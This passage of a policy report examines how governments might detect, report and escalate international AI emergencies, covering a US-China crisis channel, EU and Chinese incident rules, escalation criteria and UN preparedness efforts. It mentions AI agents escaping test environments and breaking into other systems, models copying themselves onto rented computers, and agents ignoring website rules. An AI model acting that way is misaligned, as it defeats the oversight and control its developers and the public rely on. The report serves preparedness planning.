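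The content of the alert matters as much as its timing. A government caught attacking a port would also say it was an accident, so Beijing has reason to believe the message only if it includes facts that Chinese engineers can check, such as the addresses the agent used and the minute it stopped. If the alert gives the stopping time as 2:10 p.m. Beijing time and the port's own records match, the American account becomes more credible. The match would not rule out an intelligence agency using the company's test as cover.

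| | What it would need to learn | What it would fear revealing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Whether the intruder is really gone; whether the port suffered damage; how China's military is reacting | The software flaw; what the model can do; how badly the company lost control |
| China | What the agent copied; whether other copies are running; whether anyone chose the port as a target | How its engineers caught the intruder; which systems the navy uses; how long the break-in went unnoticed |

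The flaw would be the most awkward information to share. If Washington describes it, China can protect its other ports, but Chinese hackers can also use it against unpatched American networks. If Washington keeps quiet, the same agent or a copy could get into another port. The sensible course is probably to tell the software's maker at once, give Beijing a temporary way to block the attack, and publish the details when a patch is ready.

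Suppose Beijing asks first, at 11:30 p.m. Washington time, and nobody in the American government has heard of the escape. The honest answer is "we don't know yet", which sounds evasive. The two sides could agree in advance on a first reply that only confirms receipt and promises an update within two hours, without admitting anything. WHO's 24-hour rule for initial replies about outbreaks works roughly this way.

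### How much the channel could help

The main argument for the channel is that AI accidents can look like attacks, a point Christopher LaRoche made in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as EconoTimes reports. He cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, but warns that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no shared understanding of how to respond. The channel would also help with forgeries. If a convincing video showed an American general announcing a cyber-attack, Beijing could ask over a trusted line whether it was real.

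A second benefit comes from routine. Officials who have exchanged dull messages every week know who is on the other end and what a normal answer looks like. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, advised that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The record above supports that advice. The day before the White House published its fact sheet, the leaders' talks had seemed likely to end without any formal result on AI.

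Washington and Moscow built a habit of routine communication through nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in 1988 and have exchanged thousands of notices about missiles and inspections. In 2023, Russia suspended the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches. An American and a Chinese centre for AI could start with similarly routine matters, such as definitions and test methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also suggests beginning with technical information that is not sensitive, though he thinks distrust could slow even that.

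Both governments appear to want more regular contact. Bessent boasted that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents, as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

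The channel's secrecy limits its value to other countries. Under the nuclear convention, the IAEA passes a warning to every country at risk, but an alert between Washington and Beijing reaches only one other government. If the agent in the example had also entered a port in Kenya, nobody would have had to inform Kenya. Outsiders also can't tell whether the two sides are using the channel honestly, or at all.

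It is also hard to establish whose model caused an incident. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might know no more about the attack than the American government did. If the channel covers only a government's "own" models, each side would also have to decide whether a model that one of its companies released two years ago still counts. The channel is therefore most clearly useful for an accident at a known company that has told its government what happened.

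The most serious doubt is whether the channel would survive a dispute between the two countries. After the May summit, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators from both countries were now mainly in charge of the AI talks. It attributed this to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable working relationship. But it expected the talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls, and negotiators bargaining over tariffs will be tempted to use the AI talks as leverage. China's foreign ministry describes the AI dialogue as integral to a "constructive" relationship, which is uncomfortably close to the thinking that led Beijing to cancel military talks in 2022.

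The governments could take simple steps to reduce this risk. They could put technical duty officers in charge of the channel instead of trade officials, and agree in writing to keep it open when other talks stop. Daily test messages would also help, because an unanswered test would reveal a broken or abandoned line before anyone needed it.

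## Proposals for deciding when an AI incident is an international emergency

The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency, but nobody has that role for AI. The UN's scientific panel writes reports, the network of national AI institutes compares test methods, and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing would connect only two governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, says that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The new body's purposes include promoting safe AI, but that is not the same as deciding that an emergency has begun.

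National arrangements are also limited. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information from 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. This method would underrate a government that keeps its plans secret, though secret plans are of little use for warning other countries.

### Reporting rules in Europe and the United States

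An international alarm depends on somebody reporting the incident. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

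The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice adds deadlines for the first report. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
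| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a power cut, presumably because a failing grid can get worse by the hour. Reporting a cybersecurity breach requires only a reasonable suspicion that the company's model caused it, not proof.

Two American states have their own laws on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

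*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) identifies several gaps in the European and Californian rules. Most of the triggers require confirmed harm. In California, for instance, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, but a company that discovers a theft may never learn what the thieves did with the model. Neither law lets a regulator add up many small incidents with a common cause. The AI Office learns of near misses mainly through details in follow-up reports on serious incidents, and the last report can arrive 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

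The EU has a network for cyber crises, EU-CyCLONe, which coordinates governments when an incident overwhelms one member state or significantly affects at least two. It could deal with an AI-driven attack on hospitals in France and Spain, but only because the attack hit computer networks. It has no authority outside the EU.

The first real test of the European rules came when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. The technology site The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or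 €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and therefore this kind of testing. If they are right, the exemption covers the stage when a developer is most likely to find out that it can't contain a model.

### AI in China's emergency planning

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That interpretation may be a little generous, since listing a risk doesn't establish how officials should respond to it.

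Guidelines from a Chinese national standards committee, TC260, are more practical. The September 2025 version sorts generative AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. It follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. For example, it advises companies to monitor model inputs and outputs automatically. The guidelines cover AI-generated cyber-attacks and tampering with models, among other things.

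Zhang and colleagues write that China's AI safety rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. They compare these measures to building codes that require fire resistance rather than to fire escapes, so much of what they call preparedness is prevention.

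In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that could serve as an example for emergency thresholds. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

These national systems are hard to reconcile. China grades incidents by severity, the EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Chinese and EU officials could each follow their own rules and still disagree about whether the same incident was an emergency.

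### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues wrote their criteria to give officials in different countries a common test. They borrowed from the rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, banks and computer networks. An assessor goes through the criteria in order to decide whether to escalate the incident internationally, send other countries an alert, or take no international action.

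| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Continue |
| 2. Scope | Is the system in a field the rules cover? | Continue (the proposal excludes no field) |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Did AI give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction? Are the weights of a dangerous model stolen and not contained? Has the developer lost confirmed control of a system? | Escalate at once |
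| 4. Pattern | Did a recent incident have the same root cause? | Assess the incidents together |
| 5. Severity | Has any kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Is there harm in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that requires action abroad? | Escalate |
| 7. Permanence | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate |
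| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm that could happen in other systems or countries? | Alert |

The third criterion departs furthest from existing law because it requires no confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues consider this justified when there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. WHO's list of diseases that always require notification is the closest precedent.

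The time limit for the fourth criterion depends on how long it takes to notice a pattern. Incidents that share a technical component count together if they occur within about 30 days. The limit is about 60 days for incidents that involve similar uses or groups of users, and about 90 days for incidents in which different companies' models show the same harmful behaviour.

To judge permanence, assessors consider in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, the company can regain control, engineers can restore the system, and society can return to its earlier state. They give each stage a value, *D*, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that stage and all later ones. At the start, assessors use the worst value that fits the evidence, since treating permanent damage as minor can waste the only chance to limit it.

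The paper also gives a formula for the overall damage, *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ. *C* is the cost per affected organisation, *N* is the number of organisations, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new way of operating. If corrupted data costs 200 banks €1 million each, a quarter of the damage is permanent (*D* = 0.25) and the new arrangements cost €30 million, the total is 200 × 1 × 0.25 + 30 = €80 million. In the worst case, *D* = 1, it is €230 million. Gomez and colleagues offer the formula as background and would base the first decision on the worst-case *D* alone. This is sensible when the other numbers are guesses too.

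### An invented incident at a waterworks

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch company sells AI software that sets the chlorine dose at 300 waterworks in 20 countries. On 1 March it sends out an update. On 5 March the water in a Portuguese town contains too little chlorine, and 60 people get mild stomach infections. The operators switch to manual control and discover that the software was about to cut the dose for a city of 400,000 as well.

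Portuguese officials work through the criteria. The software's records show that it lowered the dose, although a burst pipe may have contributed, so the officials continue with medium confidence that AI was a cause. None of the immediate triggers applies, because the company can still switch the software off. The officials know of no related incident. The illnesses are well below level 4, all the patients live in Portugal and recover, and the harm stopped when the operators took over. But the near miss in the city could have made thousands of people ill, and the same software runs in 19 other countries, so they send an alert.

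On 30 March, 25 days after the first case, the same fault makes 80 people mildly ill in Morocco. Assessors treat the two cases as one incident because they have the same cause and occurred within 30 days of each other. The combined harm is still below level 4, but it has now occurred in two countries, so they escalate. If the Moroccan case had come on 10 April, outside the 30-day window, assessors would have looked at it separately and probably just sent another alert.

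The decision on 5 March depended heavily on whether other waterworks were already using too little chlorine. If they were, the Dutch authorities would have had to make the supplier withdraw its update, and the Portuguese officials should have escalated that day. Only the supplier could have told them whether other waterworks were affected, and the EU's reporting rules might not have required it to, because nobody had yet suffered serious harm.

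### False alarms, missing data and disputed causes

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real cases. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude and the mass production of sexualised fake images with xAI's Grok. Two led to alerts and three to no action. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, so the exercise was good for finding unclear questions but couldn't measure how often the criteria give a wrong answer.

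The test was also inconsistent with the proposal. It dismissed a case of AI targeting in war because of a military exclusion, although the proposal excludes no field. By the paper's own estimate, that case involved the most severe harm of the ten cases.

Read literally, the sixth criterion would produce many false alarms because it sets no minimum level of harm. For example, if a chatbot gave the wrong refund to one customer in France and another in Belgium, it would have caused financial loss in two countries, and an assessor following the flowchart would have to escalate the incident. The fifth criterion requires international escalation of any severe incident, even one that a single country can handle alone, although the stated aim is to escalate only when a national response is insufficient. Adding a minimum severity to the sixth criterion and a question about national capacity to the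 fifth would probably fix these problems.

Even good criteria would produce many false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. If assessors see 1,000 incidents a year and five are true international emergencies, they might recognise four of the five and wrongly escalate 2% of the rest. Only one in six of the roughly 24 alarms would then be real, and officials would soon stop treating them as urgent. The separate alert level helps, since sending information takes much less effort than mobilising several governments.

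Continuous harm needs a different kind of trigger. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused them. But if this kind of harm counted as spreading across borders, it would trigger a permanent alert. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud. If the normal rate were 0.07% and the agreed limit 0.10%, a rise to 0.12% would be a reportable event.

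Companies hold much of the evidence that assessors would need, such as records of conversations and internal safety assessments, and few are likely to share it unless the law requires them to. In one of the ten cases, OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the activity did not meet its internal threshold. The user later carried out a mass shooting.

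Even if developers had to report incidents, an international assessor would also need reports from others, such as intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors. These groups found a Russian network that has flooded the internet with false articles, some of which AI chatbots have repeated as fact. No developer's own systems gave any sign of the campaign.

The criteria work fairly well when blame is disputed. Assessors have to decide whether AI was involved, but not which government or criminal group was behind the incident. If they are unsure about AI's role, they keep the case open while they investigate. Health officials can likewise report an outbreak before they know its cause. Blame matters again when stopping the harm requires help from a government that others suspect of causing it.

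Gomez and colleagues leave open who should apply the criteria, though a developer, its home government and a country that has suffered harm could answer the same eight questions quite differently.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Declaring an emergency is of little use if nobody can respond to it. Governments usually prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and damage, then planning for those at the top. Influenza led Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this approach suits AI especially badly because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when.

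These proposals start from what a government must be able to do. For example, officials should be able to say who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers' owner to shut them down. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely such an escape is.

In the first of the method's three steps, planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The pilot covers four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber-attacks. Within each class, three yes-or-no features give eight combinations. A cyber crisis, for example, may be intended or accidental, involve one powerful system or many widely available ones, and unfold with or without human approval. Varying the scenarios this way guards against the kind of bias found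 in an older American set, in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

Next, the planners rate each capability in each scenario. They ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, the planners choose a decision rule. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2. Under the "decisive-only" rule, its effectiveness must be 3. The scores in this example are invented:

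| Scenario | Bring in allied experts (effectiveness, side effects) | Cut off rented computers (effectiveness, side effects) |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto rented computers | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Criminals use AI to design a virus | 2, 1 | Not relevant |
| An AI-driven worm spreads through power companies | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Officials use AI to seize power | Not relevant | 1, 3 |
| **Counts under "no-regret"** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 4** |
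| **Counts under "decisive-only"** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

Bringing in experts helps in most of these crises but doesn't resolve any of them. Cutting off computers can end one of them, but it would do too much damage in the power companies' case.

The real pilot produced a similar pattern. Two capabilities, getting government institutions working and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. They fell behind only when planners counted only decisive measures, which favoured stopping people from using a model. All but one of the 13 rated capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail.

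These results are only an illustration, because the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove judgement, because a library with eight bioweapon scenarios and two cyber scenarios gives bioweapons four times the weight of cyber. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They deliberately set no triggers, so their method complements the escalation criteria without replacing them.

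The easiest of the proposed steps don't depend on the ratings. Governments can name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis now and check whether its staff know whom to call at the companies and in allied countries.

### The coordination gap between companies

Companies also have response plans, which the same lead author had examined a few months earlier in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). This conceptual paper compares the published policies of leading developers with arrangements for nuclear accidents, pandemics and critical infrastructure. It does not systematically sample or score the policies, so its findings are best read as an informed diagnosis.

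The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards. Mengesha finds much less guidance on what companies and governments should do together if those safeguards fail. The policies also treat each danger separately, with no agreed response to a cyber-attack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory, or to a model that escapes but fails to improve itself. People would be discussing the most important questions for the first time during a crisis.

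The paper also says the policies contain firm promises to hold back unsafe models. That was already becoming doubtful, because Anthropic's February 2026 policy made any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals, as Mengesha and colleagues later noted.

Mengesha attributes the gap partly to free-riding, because a company that keeps staff and computers on standby protects its rivals too. Vague plans also leave managers free to decide later. And uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments on climate change, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they all preferred to cooperate.

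The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find conflicts.

For example, a developer's plan for an escaped model might rely on a cloud provider cutting it off within an hour, while the provider's plan requires a court order that takes two days. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but the cutoff would come 47 hours later than the developer had planned for.

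Companies could still file impressive plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha suggests regular exercises and financial bonds that companies would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bonds would need careful design. Too many false alarms would damage the system's credibility, and a company with money at stake might set its triggers so high that they are never met. The plans would also interest attackers, so only some participants should see them in full.

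The registry could start in one country or between two allies, as long as others could connect to it later. Starting small is more realistic than waiting for a global agreement, though a registry without Chinese developers would miss many widely used models.

### Draft treaties, red lines and emergency powers

Chatham House advises drafting treaties before a crisis. Its main example is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The text existed years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. No sudden disaster preceded that agreement, so the example is better evidence that having a draft helps than that a crisis will get it adopted.

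A useful draft would settle the main obligations and the wording, and outline how to monitor compliance. It would be modular, because nobody knows which crisis will occur. Governments facing an AI-designed virus could adopt the parts on sharing samples and restricting access to certain models, and leave out those on financial markets. Where possible, existing bodies would enforce the rules.

Chatham House proposes letting negotiators postpone the hardest questions, including who pays and how far a treaty may limit national sovereignty. This would make drafting easier in calm times, but countries could end up arguing over these questions during an emergency. WHO's members similarly postponed the annex on sharing vaccines, and the Pandemic Agreement still lacks it.

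Some preparations don't require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border incidents.

"Red lines" would determine which events trigger these plans. They would work like the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, except that crossing one would set off a crisis response, such as alerting governments at once. People must be able to check quickly whether a line has been crossed. That would be difficult for "expert-level help with a biological weapon" and harder still for "unacceptable risk to humanity", because people would disagree about what counts. EU rules for banks' computer systems are easier to apply because they use numbers, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

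Somebody with technical knowledge has to decide whether an AI incident is an international emergency. Chatham House proposes giving national AI institutes a formal role in crises and letting their international network host rapid-response teams. But unless they also had the right to demand data, they would depend on the company under investigation to provide it.

The teams would probably begin among allies, which makes practical sense but makes it harder to assign blame in a way other countries will accept. If British and American experts concluded that a Chinese model had caused a disaster, Beijing would have little reason to accept their finding. Chatham House favours joint attribution, in which several governments investigate and name the cause together, and acknowledges that universal acceptance is rarely possible. It also suggests letting the UN's scientific panel carry out the later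 review, which might make the findings more acceptable to countries outside the alliance.

Under the proposal, governments would also need domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict the use of an AI system. An automatic trigger prevents a government from hesitating for weeks, but it also gives a government that wants more power a reason to declare that the trigger has occurred.

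Chatham House therefore wants strict transparency, outside scrutiny and limits that courts can enforce. The danger is real enough that Mengesha and colleagues list the concentration of power as one of their four classes of AI crisis. A fixed expiry date that only parliament could extend would be a sensible addition.

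## Why international forums turned to preparedness and resilience

Most proposals for AI emergencies assume that prevention may fail. Diplomats took this assumption from disaster policy, along with the words "preparedness" and "resilience". Disaster officials developed it for earthquakes and storms, which nobody can prevent. Applying it to a technology that a handful of companies build on purpose is more controversial.

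### From the Indian Ocean tsunami to the Sendai targets

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people in 14 countries. The waves took roughly two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, long enough to clear many beaches. Scientists in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system like the one in the Pacific, and the scientists had almost no contacts in the countries at risk.

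Governments were already due to meet in Kobe, in the Japanese prefecture of Hyogo, to replace a 1994 disaster strategy when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck in December 2004. The conference opened 23 days later. Four days after that, 168 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a ten-year plan for "building the resilience of nations and communities to disasters". The tsunami brought a technical meeting far more attention than it would otherwise have had. It also increased support for an Indian Ocean tsunami warning system, which began working in 2006.

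The plan was fairly easy for governments to accept. Earthquakes are a natural hazard, so no government had an industry to defend, and each country would carry out the plan itself.

In March 2015, 187 governments adopted a successor, the Sendai Framework, named after the Japanese city where they met, which the 2011 tsunami had hit. It covers man-made, technological and biological hazards as well as natural ones, so it applies to reactor accidents and epidemics and, on a natural reading, to AI failures. The framework is voluntary, but it sets seven targets for 2030. Four are to reduce deaths, the number of people affected, economic losses and damage to essential services. The other three are to increase the number of countries with disaster plans, support for poorer countries and access to early warnings. In 2017, UN members adopted 38 indicators to measure progress.

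The UN's 2023 midterm review found that the average death rate from disasters had roughly halved, while the number of people affected had risen. The fall in deaths is less impressive than it sounds, because the average depends heavily on a few very deadly disasters. The earlier period included Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which together probably killed more than 200,000 people.

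### The plan for an emergency platform

The disaster frameworks mostly guide what countries do at home. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a way to respond when one shock disrupts health, food and finance in many countries at once. He proposed an "emergency platform" in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, and published the details in a March 2023 brief. The brief describes "a set of protocols that could be activated when needed" and rules out a standing body.

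Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, lists three crises that shaped the idea: the financial crisis of 2008, COVID-19 and the food shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The platform would have worked in four steps:

1. UN officials assess how severe the shock is, how far it reaches, how many fields it affects and whether existing bodies can cope.
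2. The secretary-general consults the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the governments concerned and the relevant international institutions.
3. If the secretary-general decides to go ahead, technical experts form a task team.
4. Governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and charities agree on who will do what, and make their pledges public.

The list of possible shocks included cyber disruption. If a worm shut down ports and payment systems on three continents, for example, the UN's food agency, the International Monetary Fund and the UN's telecommunications agency would each see part of the problem. The 2021 proposal included regular exercises and permanent contact points, so the platform would have brought them together using a procedure they had already rehearsed.

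In 2021 Guterres wanted a large enough crisis to trigger the platform automatically. The later version of the proposal left the decision to the secretary-general and set no numerical threshold, on the grounds that figures can be misleading. Some critics wanted fixed numbers because a judgement could be political.

Western and northern European countries were the most vocal supporters of the platform. The main critics were China and the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Hoffman lists their objections along with those of other observers. One was that a crisis might count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries, which would exclude a debt crisis confined to poor ones. Another was that the platform might become a way of interfering in a country's internal affairs. Critics also objected that it would duplicate the work of UN agencies, that the secretary-general could already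 call people together, and that the platform came with no new money and would do nothing about the causes of crises. Some G77 members thought that whoever caused a shock should pay for the response.

These complaints pull in different directions, since some critics feared a platform with too much power and others one with too little. The negotiators dealt with them by weakening the text:

| Date | What the text provided for |
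|---|---|
| September 2021 | A platform that starts automatically in a large enough crisis |
| January 2024 | The secretary-general writes the protocols and convenes the platform, with full respect for sovereignty |
| May 2024 | Separate, temporary "emergency platforms" for different shocks |
| July 2024 | Protocols developed with member states, national consent as a principle, and no effect on the Security Council's role |
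| August 2024 | The secretary-general only presents protocols for states to consider, and an armed conflict does not count by itself |
| September 2024 | No platform |

Hoffman, writing when the August draft was the latest, expected some kind of coordination mechanism to survive, but none did. Action 54 of *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024) asks the secretary-general to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities" and without duplicating others' work.

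Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others objected even to this and proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty, as reported in Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024). The General Assembly declined to act on the amendment and adopted the Pact by consensus on 22 September. Guterres then said that the Pact included measures "to mount an immediate and co-ordinated response to complex shocks", according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*, but the Pact only requested that approaches be considered.

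The secretary-general can still improvise a response without a platform, as Guterres did in April 2022 when he set up a group on food, energy and finance. But the UN lost the criteria, contact points and exercises that have to be in place before a crisis.

Follow-up has been modest. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, an internal UN team had mapped the existing mechanisms and written a short paper by mid-2025, and officials planned to consult member states in the last quarter of that year. Governments are due to review the whole Pact by September 2028. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes slow progress on several of the Pact's goals but warns that funding and political support for international organisations are declining fast. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the idea will need a new sponsor.

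### One word with several meanings

Governments that would not give the UN an emergency procedure still put "resilience" into many declarations. This is easy because the word means different things in different forums.

| Text | What should be resilient | Against what | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai Framework, 2015 | Communities and countries | Natural and man-made hazards | Early warnings |
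| G7 leaders, June 2026 | Supply chains, energy supplies and finance | Conflict, export restrictions and market shocks | Oil reserves |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | The digital sector and the power grids it relies on | Shortages, natural disasters and other outside shocks | Grid modernisation and efficient use of energy |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Society | Harm from general-purpose AI | Offline back-ups |
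| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Society | Misuse and failures of AI | Shared incident reports |

The G7 leaders met at Evian while a conflict was disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and their statement reflects it. They want to strengthen "the resilience of our economies" through varied and reliable suppliers. They also encourage oil-importing countries to hold 90 days of reserves and call for "crisis preparedness" in connection with the International Monetary Fund and development banks. Their paragraph on frontier AI does not mention "resilience" and uses "preparedness" only about quantum technologies, which may one day break today's encryption.

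The G7 digital ministers have a section on "resilience and resource efficiency", which covers the electricity and raw materials that AI consumes and how to keep the digital sector going when either runs short. Their section on secure AI mentions resilience only once, as something governments can use technology to build. One of the seven themes of the New Delhi summit that February was "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency", which also dealt largely with AI that needs less energy and computing power.

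The digital ministers mostly want AI to keep working through outside shocks, while safety researchers want society to be able to withstand shocks caused by AI. A data centre with its own power station and spare network connections is resilient in the ministers' sense, but those features would also make it harder to shut down a model running there if it got out of control.

The ambiguity of "resilience" is useful to negotiators, because a government that wants more power stations and one that worries about engineered viruses can both sign the same statement. But signing it is weak evidence that either government will prepare for an AI emergency.

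### What the safety researchers propose

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define resilience as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. They sort measures by these four functions, with examples such as the following:

| Threat | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Trace contacts and quarantine | Use stockpiled vaccines and drugs | Strengthen international biosecurity rules |
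| Cyber-attack | Require a second proof of identity at login | Isolate infected systems and run essential services on back-ups | Restore data from offline copies | Reward good security and collect incident reports |
| Fake images and video | Teach people how such fakes work | Detect and label them as they spread | Notify those affected and correct the record | Make those responsible legally liable |

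The "resist" column includes prevention. A company that refuses to synthesize the DNA of a dangerous virus makes an attack less likely, whereas a vaccine stockpile only limits the damage. By this definition of resilience, people who call for more of it may also be asking for more prevention.

Measures in one field can fail because of weaknesses in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a bank with perfect back-ups could still be disrupted if its telephone company had none.

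Bengio and colleagues call the evidence that preparedness and resilience measures work against AI harms "sparse". Responses to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. Most of the supporting evidence comes from research on disasters, health and climate, where preparation has reduced vulnerability and improved recovery. This research is a reasonable starting point, but an attacker with a capable model, unlike a flood, looks for gaps in defences.

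AI can also strengthen the defence. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one. But a government that funds such tools may also speed up attacks. One study cited in the safety report found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Funding is also short. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting society's systems. OpenAI and its partners have pledged $500 billion over four years for their Stargate data centres, and the British grants would cover a little over 20 minutes of that spending. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money is meant to support.

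The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a research agenda whose first edition, in 2025, had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. The second edition came from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth part, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. They report, for instance, that new models have raised the number of flaws researchers find in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

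The resilience chapter has three main subjects. Researchers should learn to monitor AI across society, including the models that companies use internally before outsiders have seen them. Companies and governments should prepare for incidents and share reports about them. AI agents, which act on the internet with little supervision, need identities that others can check. If an agent places 10,000 false orders with a pharmacy, an identity attached to each order could be used to trace whoever runs the agent. Some popular agents already ignore simpler rules, such as those that websites publish in files for automated visitors.

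More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff from leading American and Chinese developers, contributed to the consensus. They set research priorities but did not commit their governments or employers to anything.

### Why the language spread

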